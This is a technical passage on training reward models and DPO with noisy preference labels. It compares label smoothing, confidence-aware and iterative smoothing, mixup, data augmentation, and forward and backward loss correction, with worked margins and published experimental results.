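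Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, brought smoothing to language models in 2023 in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. His method, conservative DPO, puts DPO's implicit reward into the smoothed loss and treats s as the probability that a label is wrong. If careful people would all agree and 5% of labels are flipped, 0.95 is a reasonable target for a single label, which has a 95% chance of being right. Over many similar pairs, however, the method counts the flips twice, because the labels already favour the better reply only 95% of the time and smoothing lowers the average target to 90.5%. The margin settles at 2.25 instead of the 2.94 that the flipped labels alone would give.

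Conservative DPO prevents infinite margins. At the margin that minimizes the loss, the policy's odds of the winner over the loser are ((1 − s)/s)^(1/β) times what they were under the reference model. With s = 0.1, this factor is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1, so the cap may have little practical effect when the KL penalty is weak.

A more recent test of label smoothing used GRAM, the reward model named in the 2025 paper's title. GRAM is a language model that reads a prompt and two replies and outputs "A" or "B". It was first trained to write pairs of replies, without preference labels, and then fine-tuned on labelled comparisons with s = 0.1. Here the margin m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters, so training a text generator with smoothing amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on the margin.

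In Wang and colleagues' version with 3 billion parameters, smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6%. Standard smoothing, which in language models normally spreads s over the whole vocabulary instead of giving it all to the other letter, reached 82.5%. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the best rate depended on the test. Accuracy peaked at 71.9% with s near 0.01 on new pairs from the same source as the training data, and at 85.1% with s = 0.1 on RewardBench. Higher rates lowered accuracy on both tests. Leaving out the unlabelled first stage lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 3.9 points, so that stage contributed more than smoothing did.

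Accuracy may understate the benefit of smoothing. Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots on the scores of generative reward models that had skipped the first stage. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to those of a baseline system 6.8% of the time without smoothing in the reward model and 8.8% with standard smoothing, although the two reward models differed by less than a point on RewardBench. This is possibly because these models use a probability as the reward. Margins of 5 and 10 both give a probability above 99%, so an overconfident model gives nearly the same reward to a good reply and a very good one. The researchers added no wrong labels in any of these experiments, so the gains are evidence that smoothing reduces overfitting, but only weak evidence of how well it works when labels are flipped.

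### Letting the rate follow the model's confidence

A single rate treats an obvious pair and a near-tie alike, although the best rate for one label ranges from 0 to one half. Huang and colleagues therefore propose confidence-aware smoothing, which they apply to DPO. The ideal rate depends on the true preference probability, and nobody can estimate that from one label, so the algorithm pools pairs on which the model is about equally confident:

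1. For each pair in a batch, compute the model's probability that the recorded winner is better.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by how far that probability is from 50%. A pair at 90% and a pair at 10% go into the same bin.
3. In each bin, keep a running count of how often the model's favourite differs from the recorded winner. That share, blended with a starting value, becomes the bin's smoothing rate.
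4. Train on the batch with these rates, and repeat.

Consider the pairs where the model gives one response a 65% to 70% probability of being preferred. If the labels favour the other response in 30% of those pairs, they all get s = 0.3. Ordinary training already produces these probabilities, so the method adds almost no computation.

Huang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the predicted probability settles at 1 − 2p(1 − p) when p is above one half, and at 2p(1 − p) when it is below. For example, an 80% preference becomes 68%. A true margin of Δ becomes log cosh Δ, keeping the sign of Δ. The table compares this with constant smoothing for a single pair with unlimited labels.

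| True margin | s = 0.2, clean labels | s = 0.2, 20% flips | Confidence-aware, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 3.31 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 7.31 |

Unlike constant smoothing, which flattens strong preferences, confidence-aware smoothing flattens weak ones. It reduces large margins by only about 0.69 but shrinks a margin of 0.1 to 0.005. This keeps the distinction between a safe reply and a dangerous one, but in a separate reward model it would erase most of the differences among similar replies, which are what a policy usually produces. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that policy training would then be slow.

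The experiments are encouraging but don't test wrong labels. In simulated logistic regression with few examples relative to the number of parameters, smoothing at the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. That simulation used the true probabilities, which a real system would have to estimate. Huang and colleagues also trained language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, and both GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM scored the results higher than those of DPO with a constant smoothing rate. The advantage held at each of the three constant rates they tried on the smaller model.

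*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which some replies are compared far more often than others. Three replies have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. That single comparison has a 0.27 probability of favouring the third reply. If it does, minimising the logistic loss drives the third reply's learned reward to infinity, and a policy trained on that reward chooses a reply whose true reward is 0.

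The remedy is to update the labels during training. After each pass over the data, every label becomes a weighted average of its current value and the model's prediction, with weight b on the prediction. The reward model learns the common pair quickly, before its labels have changed much, so the margin approaches 1. On the rare pair, the label moves towards the model's prediction before the reward model has learned much from it. The common comparisons raise the first reply's reward to about 0.5 and lower the second's to about −0.5, while the third's stays near its starting value of 0. The reward model therefore correctly ranks the first reply highest.

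The end point of the process is less clear. Zhu and colleagues describe it with differential equations and prove that these have a single resting point, with a margin of 0 and a label of one half. The model passes close to the observed preference frequencies but moves away from them if training continues, so recovering them depends on stopping in time. However, the equations simplify the algorithm. If the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, the equations move labels that favour A towards a 70% chance for A and labels that favour B towards a 30% chance for A, whereas the algorithm as written moves both towards 70%.

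With that rule, a single pair trained in small steps doesn't collapse to zero. It stops at the margin m that solves

σ(m) + κm = p̂

where p̂ is the share of labels for A, and κ is b divided by the model's effective step size on that pair, which grows with the number of comparisons. The ordinary loss with an added penalty of κm²/2 has the same solution. If κ is 0.01 for a pair with 1,000 labels, it is 10 for a pair with one label. A true margin of 1 on the first pair comes out as about 0.95, and the single label on the second moves its margin by only 0.05. The method thus approaches recovery where labels are plentiful and flattens the rest. It does not remove flips, because p̂ is the share of recorded labels, right or wrong.

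In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true preferences. They used it to relabel the HH-RLHF comparisons by sampling from the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained three smaller reward models on the result. With the ordinary loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two passes, while with iterative smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model lost true reward after a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed model kept improving. The only noise in the labels was ordinary disagreement, with no added flips. The researchers also found that returning to the best checkpoint after each pass helped, because a bad round of new labels could damage the model.

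### Ambiguity or confirmed mistakes

Both methods use the model's confidence to assess the labels it was trained on. In the earlier example of a request for a singer's home address, the label might wrongly favour the reply that gives an address, even though the model assigns a 99% probability to refusal being the better reply.

Confidence-aware smoothing uses the rate at which labels contradict the model when it assigns 99% probability to one response. If that rate is 4%, a label that wrongly favours giving the address becomes a 96% preference for giving it, and pushes the model almost as hard as it would without smoothing. The rate measures how reliable labels are on similar pairs, but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also doesn't distinguish labelling errors from real disagreement. If 20% of labels are flipped on pairs where people would otherwise agree, the measured disagreement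 is 20%, the same as if people were really split 80/20, and the method shrinks the margin from 1.39 to 0.75.

Iterative smoothing handles the same pair better. With b = 0.7, the value that Zhu and colleagues used for language models, the wrong label's probability for the address falls from 100% to 31% after one pass and, if the model's prediction doesn't change, to 10% after two. But if the model has already memorised the label and gives the address a 90% chance, the first pass only lowers the label to 93%.

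On the first pass over the data, a model predicts each label before training on it, so its disagreement with the labels is a fair estimate of how unreliable they are. On later passes, the model has already trained on the labels, and it disagrees less with the wrong ones as it memorises them. Confidence-aware smoothing then lowers its smoothing rates, which makes memorisation easier. Huang and colleagues trained their smaller model for one pass and the larger one for two, so this feedback loop had little time to develop.

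There is some evidence that a reward model's confidence can separate labelling errors from ambiguous comparisons. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, compared the average margins of ten reward models on held-out HH-RLHF pairs with GPT-4's labels for those pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label 96% of the time where the models most strongly favoured the recorded winner, 54% where the average margin was near zero, and only 16% where they most strongly favoured the recorded loser. The 54% is about what one would expect from near-ties. Most labels in the last group are probably wrong, but a method that uses only the model's confidence, and ignores which reply it favours, treats them like the most reliable labels in the dataset.

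Consistent errors are harder to catch. If hurried annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time when it is wrong, a reward model learns to predict that choice and disagrees with only 20% of those labels. Ten models trained on the same labels will all learn the same bias. GPT-4 might not detect it either if it also tends to favour longer answers.

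## Mixup and other data augmentation

Mixup is a form of data augmentation, which makes extra training examples out of existing ones. It softens labels by averaging examples and their labels, whereas label smoothing softens each label on its own. Most other kinds of augmentation change the example but keep its label, so if the label was wrong, the new example has the same wrong label.

### Mixup on images

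Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for classifiers in *mixup*. For two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the new example is

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends an image of a cat with an image of a dog and sets the target to 70% cat and 30% dog. The algorithm draws λ at random from a symmetric Beta distribution, whose parameter α controls how strongly it mixes. At α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 8, 90% of the weights lie between 0.3 and 0.7. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

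The partners and mixing weights keep changing, so the network rarely trains on the same example twice, which makes individual labels hard to memorise. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They replaced some training labels with random ones, left the test labels intact, and compared mixup with ordinary training and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The table gives the test error at the end of training.

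| Training labels replaced | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 35.1% | 30.9% |

With 20% of the labels replaced, the ordinary network eventually reproduced over 99% of the corrupted labels, while the mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them.

These numbers are too optimistic for comparisons, which have only two possible labels. Replacing 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with uniformly random ones leaves the true class with 28% of the labels and each wrong class with only 8%. The same corruption would leave 60% of comparisons labelled correctly and 40% incorrectly.

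### What to average in a comparison

Let the label y be 1 if the annotator preferred response A and 0 if the annotator preferred response B. Mixing two comparisons then means averaging the two A's, the two B's and the two labels:

Ã = λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂, B̃ = λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂, ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The reward model scores Ã and B̃ and is trained with the logistic loss, using ỹ as a soft target. This loss has the same form as the smoothed loss.

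For a simulated robot, A and B are clips made of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, so two clips of equal length can be averaged step by step. Words can't be averaged directly, but a language model turns its input into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and these can be averaged.

The margin that mixup produces depends on which layer is mixed. A typical reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, so mixing there gives a margin of exactly λm₁ + (1 − λ)m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the margins (A's score minus B's) of the two original comparisons. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the values being mixed. Mixing raw clips or earlier layers gives a different margin, because the layers between that point and the last are not linear.

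### A wrong label inside a mixture

Mixup can combine two of the HH-RLHF pairs from earlier. We assume the label in the address pair correctly favours A, the refusal. The label in the study pair wrongly favours B over A, the sensible advice. With weight 0.7 on the address pair, the mixed label is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and with the weights swapped it is 0.3. If both labels were right, the mixed label would be 1 in either case.

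Mixing therefore replaces one target that is off by 1 and one that is correct with two targets that are off by 0.3 and 0.7. The total error is unchanged, but it is spread across both targets. At a flip rate of 20%, 36% of mixtures contain at least one wrong label. The mixed target falls on the wrong side of one half only if the label with the larger weight is wrong, which still happens 20% of the time.

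The wrong label now also affects the address pair. Suppose the model ranks both pairs correctly, each by a margin of 3, and the pairs are mixed in the last layer. The mixed margin is 3 and the predicted probability is 95.3%, but the target is 70%, so training pushes the margin down with strength 0.253. The address pair receives 70% of that push, or 0.177, although its label was right. The study pair receives the remaining 0.076. Without mixing, its wrong label would have pushed its margin down with strength 0.953.

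This result depends on which study reply comes first. If the dataset lists the study pair the other way round, A is the useless reply and the label is 1. The mixed margin is then 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 and the target is 1, so the address pair gets an upward push of 0.162. The average push on the address pair over the two orders is −0.007, and it would be the same if the study pair were labelled correctly. This is because swapping A and B also swaps the label, so the study pair adds the same amount to the target on average, whichever reply the annotator chose. With last-layer mixing and random order, a wrong label therefore adds random variation to the training of the pairs mixed with it, but no consistent bias.

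### Why the order of the replies matters

Many preference datasets for language models store each comparison as (preferred, rejected) instead of listing the replies in random order, so every label is 1. Averaging these labels always gives 1, so mixup doesn't soften the targets. The loss −log σ(λm₁ + (1 − λ)m₂) keeps falling as the margins grow, just as it does without mixup. Wrongly labelled pairs, which have the worse reply in the preferred position, also get a target of 1, with no allowance for the chance that the label is wrong.

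This is easy to miss because the ordinary logistic loss is the same whichever reply comes first. The fix is to swap the two replies in a random half of the pairs and change those labels to 0 before mixing. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that mixing only images that share a label did not bring mixup's usual gains.

### How far mixup holds the margins down

With random order, mixup puts a limit on the margins. The limit is simple to calculate if we assume last-layer mixing with all weights equally likely, plentiful labels, and the same true margin for every pair. In half the mixtures the two better replies are on the same side. In the other half they are on opposite sides and partly cancel. Setting the average slope of the loss to zero gives the best margin M:

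tanh(M/2) + ∫₀¹ u·tanh(uM/2) du = (4/3)(2p̃ − 1)

Here p̃ is the share of recorded labels that favour the better reply, and the integral comes from the mixtures that partly cancel. Ordinary training would give tanh(M/2) = 2p̃ − 1.

| True margin | Mixup, clean labels | No mixup, 20% flips | Mixup, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
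| 8 | 3.53 | 1.39 | 1.36 |

On clean labels, mixup flattens strong preferences and barely changes weak ones. Even a unanimous preference levels off at about 3.5, whereas it would grow without limit under the logistic loss alone. The last two columns are nearly identical, so mixup does not correct for flipped labels when labels are plentiful, but unlike label smoothing, it doesn't make the flattening much worse.

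Stronger mixing does not lower the limit on the margin. At α = 32, where nearly all weights are close to one half, the margin for a unanimous preference settles at about 4.7. Mixing two pairs with opposite labels in equal parts gives a margin close to zero whatever the individual margins are, so such mixtures do little to limit them.

Mixup creates errors of its own when a dataset contains both strong and weak preferences, as real datasets do. Suppose a pair with a true margin of 4, where people prefer A 98% of the time, is mixed in equal parts with an evenly split pair. The averaged label is 74%, but the averaged margin is 2, which corresponds to 88%. Training on the mixture therefore pushes the model to lower a margin that was already right, even though both original labels were correct.

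Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, prove a general version of this for classifiers. Mixup produces some wrong labels unless the true label probabilities change in a straight line between examples, and the more they curve, the more wrong labels there are. Early in training the network learns the real pattern, helped by the many extra examples. Later it starts fitting the wrong labels.

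Liu and colleagues trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 set without other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes over the data, which did not happen with ordinary training. The decline was worse with only 30% of the images, and came much later when they also cropped and mirrored the images. Language reward models usually train for one or two passes, so they are unlikely to reach the point where accuracy falls. Robot reward models are at greater risk because developers often retrain them on the same few hundred comparisons each time new ones arrive.

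### Mixup for robots, and an objection

Heo, Lee and colleagues applied mixup to robot learning in *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning* (2025). Their method adds linear combinations of labelled comparisons to the training data. Unlike methods that filter out suspect labels, it needs no extra model or training stage. One filtering method, *RIME* (2024), screens labels with a discriminator but still needs more feedback as the error rate rises.

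Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, object that false labels can spread through the mixtures and degrade what the model learns. The address pair shows how that happens in a single mixture. Xie and colleagues don't test whether it does harm overall, because they never compare their method with mixup, only with a baseline modelled on PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for training robots from comparisons. The cancellation described above suggests that the damage should be limited under last-layer mixing. It may not be limited when raw clips are mixed, because the reward of an averaged clip can be almost anything.

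Their alternative avoids averaging altogether. It starts with all the reward functions that a neural network can represent and discards those that disagree with the annotator, as follows:

1. Keep 16 reward models drawn from the functions that remain.
2. Pick ten pairs of clips on which these models disagree, and ask for labels.
3. Let each label cast one vote for every reward function that ranks the pair the same way.
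4. Discard the functions that fall short of a set number of votes, and repeat.

If a reward function needed all ten votes, one wrong label would permanently eliminate the true reward. The method therefore assumes that at most a share γ of the labels in each batch is wrong. With γ = 20%, a function needs only eight of the ten votes, so the true reward is never eliminated if no batch has more than two wrong labels. This assumption is stronger than an average flip rate of 20%, because if each label flipped independently at that rate, about a third of all batches would contain three or more wrong labels.

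In simulation, flipped labels hurt the new method less than the baseline. On a walking task, where planning with the true reward scored 473, the baseline fell from 444 with correct labels to 277 with 30% of them flipped, while the new method fell from 459 to 417. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, the baseline fell from 143 to 43 and the new method from 138 to 111. Xie and colleagues set γ to the actual flip rate in these runs, which nobody would know in practice, although on the walking task a γ of 30% worked about as well when the true rate was 20%. The baseline also averaged 3 reward models and the new method 16, which may explain part of the difference.

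Votes depend only on which clip gets the higher reward, so this method is designed to learn the ranking and ignores the margins. Mixup keeps some information about the margins, but the flips have distorted it, so it may be of limited use.

### Mixing text

There is very little evidence on mixup for language reward models. The closest work mixes language data for other purposes.

*SFTMix* (2024) applies mixup to instruction tuning, which trains a language model to imitate good answers. A reference model first sorts the training examples into those it predicts confidently and those it doesn't. Training then pairs a confident example with an unconfident one, averages their internal representations and their target words, and adds the loss on these mixtures to the usual loss. Most of this could carry over to a reward model's last layer, but SFTMix trains on written answers rather than comparisons,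 so its data has no preference labels that could be reversed.

*LM-mixup* (2025) avoids averaging words by having a language model generate the mixed text. The result is readable, but nothing ensures that it combines the two texts in the intended ratio, such as 70% to 30%, and it is hard to say what preference label a blend of two replies should have.

*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to train models that answer questions about images. Mixup supplies the losing side of each comparison. The model learns to assign the reference answer a higher probability when given the clean image than when given a blend of that image with another. The required margin is roughly one minus the clean image's share of the blend, so it is small when the blend is hard to tell from the original. No annotator makes these comparisons, so there are no annotation errors for mixup to soften.

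None of these methods trains a reward model on human comparisons with flipped labels. The case for using mixup in that setting rests on image results and on an analogy between averaging pictures and averaging embeddings. Mixup may well help against memorisation, but a developer should not expect the gains shown in the CIFAR-10 table.

### Changing the example and keeping the label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training robots from few comparisons. It cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the original label, on the assumption that the teacher would still prefer the same one. The two stretches have the same length, because the model adds up reward over time, but their starting points are chosen separately at random. This assumption usually holds for a steady gait, but it can fail if the robot falls over near the end of a clip and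 the crop removes the fall.

SURF also labels new pairs itself. If the reward model gives one clip in an unlabelled pair a probability above 99% (or 99.9%, on some tasks) of being preferred, the algorithm labels that clip the winner and trains on the pair. On one manipulation task, a robot trained with SURF succeeded nearly every time after a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE alone succeeded about half the time. The comparisons came from a scripted teacher that never made a mistake, so the result is evidence that SURF saves labels, but not that it resists wrong ones.

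Wrong labels could cause problems for both parts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and cropping makes ten versions of each pair. The dataset now has 10,000 pairs and 2,000 wrong labels, so the flip rate is the same, but each error appears ten times. Collecting nine new labels for a mislabelled pair would probably correct the error by majority vote, but adding nine crops only repeats it.

The confidence threshold offers less protection than it seems to. At a flip rate of 20%, a reward model whose probabilities match the recorded label frequencies never gives either response in a pair more than an 80% chance of being preferred, so no new pair would reach the 99% threshold. If many pairs do reach it, the model has become more confident than its labels justify, often by memorising them. Training on its own labels with a hard target of 1 then increases the margin further and reinforces its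 confident mistakes.

Cropping makes some memorisation harder, because a network can't identify a mislabelled clip by its exact first frame if that frame keeps changing. The network can still identify the clip by anything that remains after cropping, such as an odd posture.

Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, work with robots that see through a camera. They blur part of each image, give the blurred pair the original label, and add a second loss that penalises the reward model for scoring a clip and its blurred version differently. On three simulated tasks, again with an error-free teacher, this beat PEBBLE, mostly by learning faster at the start. The blurring was meant to make the reward ignore unimportant regions, but the printed formula blurs the pixels that changed between frames, which the method treats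 as important. It is therefore unclear what the model learned to ignore.

If a label is wrong, its copies repeat the error. The added loss avoids this because it uses no labels. It only requires two versions of the same clip to score the same, which is correct whichever clip the teacher preferred.

### Paraphrases and counterfactual replies

Data augmentation for language reward models means rewriting the replies. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content, while a counterfactual reply changes only one feature, such as length or tone. Both are meant to stop the reward model from relying on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with good replies but don't make them good.

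Whether this helps with a wrong label depends on where the new label comes from. In the tax question, a hurried annotator preferred a long, confident, wrong answer to a short, correct one. If a developer trims the long answer to the length of the short one and copies the label, the dataset gains a second comparison that favours the wrong answer. Removing the length shortcut makes the error more harmful, because the reward model has to fit the new comparison using something other than length, perhaps the confident tone or the false content itself.

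Other augmentation methods label new comparisons according to how they are constructed. One method pads the correct answer with empty sentences, pairs it with the original, and sets the target to one half. The loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns to give no extra reward for padding. Another method takes a good answer to a different question and labels it the loser because it doesn't address the prompt. Neither label depends on the annotator's choice, so the annotator's mistakes can't carry over.

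Such comparisons can counteract a bias towards length even when the human labels contain it, but they do not correct those labels. If a developer adds 1,000 constructed pairs to 1,000 human ones with a flip rate of 20%, the overall rate falls to 10%, but the human labels are wrong as often as before. Only the human labels carry information about which of two relevant answers people prefer.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye et al., 2025) discourages shortcuts without creating new examples by building invariance to them into the training objective. Its reward models became more accurate on material unlike the training data, and the policies trained on them relied less on shortcuts. The method improves which features the reward model uses, but an annotator who misread a pair can still teach it the wrong preference.

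## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Label smoothing and mixup don't require knowing how many labels are wrong. A developer who knows the flip rate can in principle do better, because uniform flips change every preference probability by the same invertible formula. Loss correction builds the inverse into the training loss, so that with enough data, noisy labels lead to the same reward model as clean ones.

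### The transition matrix

A transition matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each recorded label. With uniform flips at a rate of 20%, it looks like this:

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| A is truly preferred | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B is truly preferred | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two error rates need not be equal. For the bored annotator who tends to click the left-hand summary, the row for "left is better" is 0.95 and 0.05, and the row for "right is better" is 0.20 and 0.80. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to correct a loss for problems with two labels, provided the two error rates add up to less than one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to any number of classes and to neural networks. Both papers assume that an error depends only on the true label,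 so neither covers flip rates that vary with the content of the pair.

### Forward correction

Forward correction adds the noise to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. If σ(m) is the model's probability that people truly prefer the recorded winner, the probability of seeing that label is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), and the loss is

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m))

In the example with replies A, B and C, the true margin between A and C is 4, and 78.9% of the labels favour A after 20% are flipped. The ordinary loss fits those labels with a margin of 1.32. The forward loss is lowest where 0.2 + 0.6σ(m) = 0.789, which gives σ(m) = 0.982 and recovers the true margin of 4. Christiano and colleagues' adjustment for random answers was forward correction with ε = 5%.

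Forward correction also reduces the influence of labels that the model considers unlikely. Suppose the model prefers A by a margin of 3 and the label says B. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient that lowers the margin has magnitude 0.953. Under the forward loss with ε = 0.2, its magnitude is 0.119, because a flip already explains the label well.

### Backward correction

Backward correction leaves the prediction alone and combines the losses for the two possible labels. Let ℓ(m) be the logistic loss for the recorded label and ℓ(−m) the loss for the opposite one. The corrected loss is

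((1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. We can check that this works on a pair where everyone prefers A and the model's margin is 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a label favouring A and 1.313 for a label favouring B.

- 80% of the time, the label says A, and the corrected loss is 4/3 × 0.313 − 1/3 × 1.313 = −0.020.
- 20% of the time, the label says B, and the corrected loss is 4/3 × 1.313 − 1/3 × 0.313 = 1.647.

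The average is 0.313, the loss on a clean label. The two are equal at any margin, because the loss for A has an average weight of 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 and the loss for B has one of 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.

In general, the weights come from the inverse of the transition matrix. For the annotator who favours the left, a "left" label gets weights of 1.07 and −0.07, and a "right" label gets 1.27 and −0.27. Clicks on the right count for more because this annotator makes too few of them. The correction works only if the dataset still records which side each summary was on.

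Patrini and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for backward correction than for forward correction. The average backward loss equals the clean loss for every set of predictions. The forward loss only has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, and only if the network is flexible enough to reach it. This matters when no reward fits people's true preferences exactly, because backward correction still leads to the reward that clean data would have given, while forward correction may lead to a different one. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, both corrections recover the true margins, whichever pairs the developers collected. In the earlier example where flips pushed the best reply, D, below A, either correction puts D back on top.

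Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 10% of the labels flipped uniformly, accuracy was 84.6% without correction and 85.3% with either correction. With 5% flipped in one direction and 40% in the other, it was 58.1% without correction, 80.9% with forward correction and 82.1% with backward correction. Uneven flips reduce accuracy more because they shift the point at which the most likely recorded label changes from one class to the other. Here, a review needs an 82% chance of belonging to the often-flipped class before that class becomes its most likely recorded label. Uniform flips leave that point at 50%, so correcting a reward model for them should improve its margins more than its accuracy.

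### Label smoothing in reverse

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the backward loss simplifies to

ℓ(m) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) · m

The smoothed loss is ℓ(m) + s·m. Backward correction has the same form but uses a negative s, chosen to undo the flips, so it rewards large margins instead of penalising them. Both methods add only a linear term to the ordinary loss, so the resulting losses stay convex and are easy to minimise for linear models. Natarajan and colleagues show that the hinge loss is no longer convex after correction.

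*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves the equivalence for classifiers and tests whether a positive or negative smoothing rate s works better. On a small two-class set of DNA sequences with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 76.0% with s = 0.4, 80.6% without smoothing and 83.0% with s = −2, the rate that matches the flips. It rose to 84.5% with s = −4. With clean labels the order was reversed, and accuracy was 3.4 points higher with s = 0.4 than with s = −2.

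Lukasik and colleagues found ordinary (positive) smoothing competitive with loss correction, and Wei and colleagues found much the same at moderate noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 85.1% without smoothing. With 60% wrong, positive smoothing fell to 73.2%, below the 75.3% reached without smoothing, while negative smoothing reached 77.4%. This fits the theory fairly well, since high flip rates leave little signal for positive smoothing to flatten.

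### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues put DPO's implicit reward into the backward loss and called the result robust DPO. The backward loss also works for a separate reward model. They also considered the forward loss but rejected it because its average over the random flips differs from the clean loss. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the averaged forward loss still has the same minimizer as the clean loss.

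They compare the methods by how strongly each label pushes the margin towards the response it favours. Conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, subtracts ε from DPO's push, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The next table applies this to a pair where everyone prefers A, the model already favours A by a margin of 3, and 20% of the labels are wrong. Positive numbers indicate an upward push on the margin.

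| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | −0.953 | −0.153 |
| Conservative DPO, s = 0.2 | −0.153 | −0.753 | −0.273 |
| Robust DPO | 0.381 | −1.286 | 0.047 |
| Forward correction | 0.035 | −0.119 | 0.004 |

On clean labels, DPO would push this margin up with strength 0.047. Robust DPO matches that on average by strengthening the push from every label, including the wrong ones. Forward correction also pushes the margin in the right direction on average, but each push is much smaller.

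The robust DPO loss differs from the conservative DPO loss by a minus sign and a constant factor, and the two are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the robust DPO loss with a plus sign and without the division by 1 − 2ε, which makes it the conservative DPO loss. Copying that formula will make the flattening worse.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in robust DPO's learned parameters is at most proportional to

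(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the same error bound under flips therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as for finding the majority preference on a single pair. At a flip rate of 5% that is only 1.2 times as many, but at 40% it is 25 times. If the reference policy's replies are varied enough, a similar bound holds for the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best one.

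The proof assumes that ε is known and that the parameters are bounded. For the error to vanish as data accumulate, the policy must also be log-linear, meaning that only the last layer of the network is trained. For a full neural network, the bound contains extra terms that more data don't remove. The bound also has a hidden constant, which is inversely proportional to the slope of the sigmoid at the largest margin the policy can express. If that margin is 2, the constant includes a factor of about 10, and if it is 8, a factor of about 3,000. The result is therefore more informative about how the error grows with ε than about how many comparisons a real project needs.

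### Film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb. Given the first 20 tokens of a review, the model had to finish it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with a maximum of 1. For each opening, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled four continuations and compared all six pairs, keeping only those whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs after flipping each label with probability 0.4.

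After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. SLiC and IPO, which use different losses, reached 0.90 and 0.82.

The three DPO variants rank in the order the theory predicts. The classifier's clean labels for a given pair always agree, so the true margin is in effect infinite. At 40% flips, the margin that minimises the loss is only 0.41 for DPO and 0.08 for conservative DPO with s = 0.4, while robust DPO has no such limit. With β = 0.1, for example, the DPO and conservative DPO margins would multiply the odds of the better continuation by 57 and 2.2 respectively.

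Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with separate reward models and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The average reward was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with noisy labels and the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction. Smoothing helped here, although it had hurt in DPO. One possible reason is that a policy can still train well on a separate reward model with small margins as long as their order is right, so the protection from overfitting outweighed the harm from flattening the margins.

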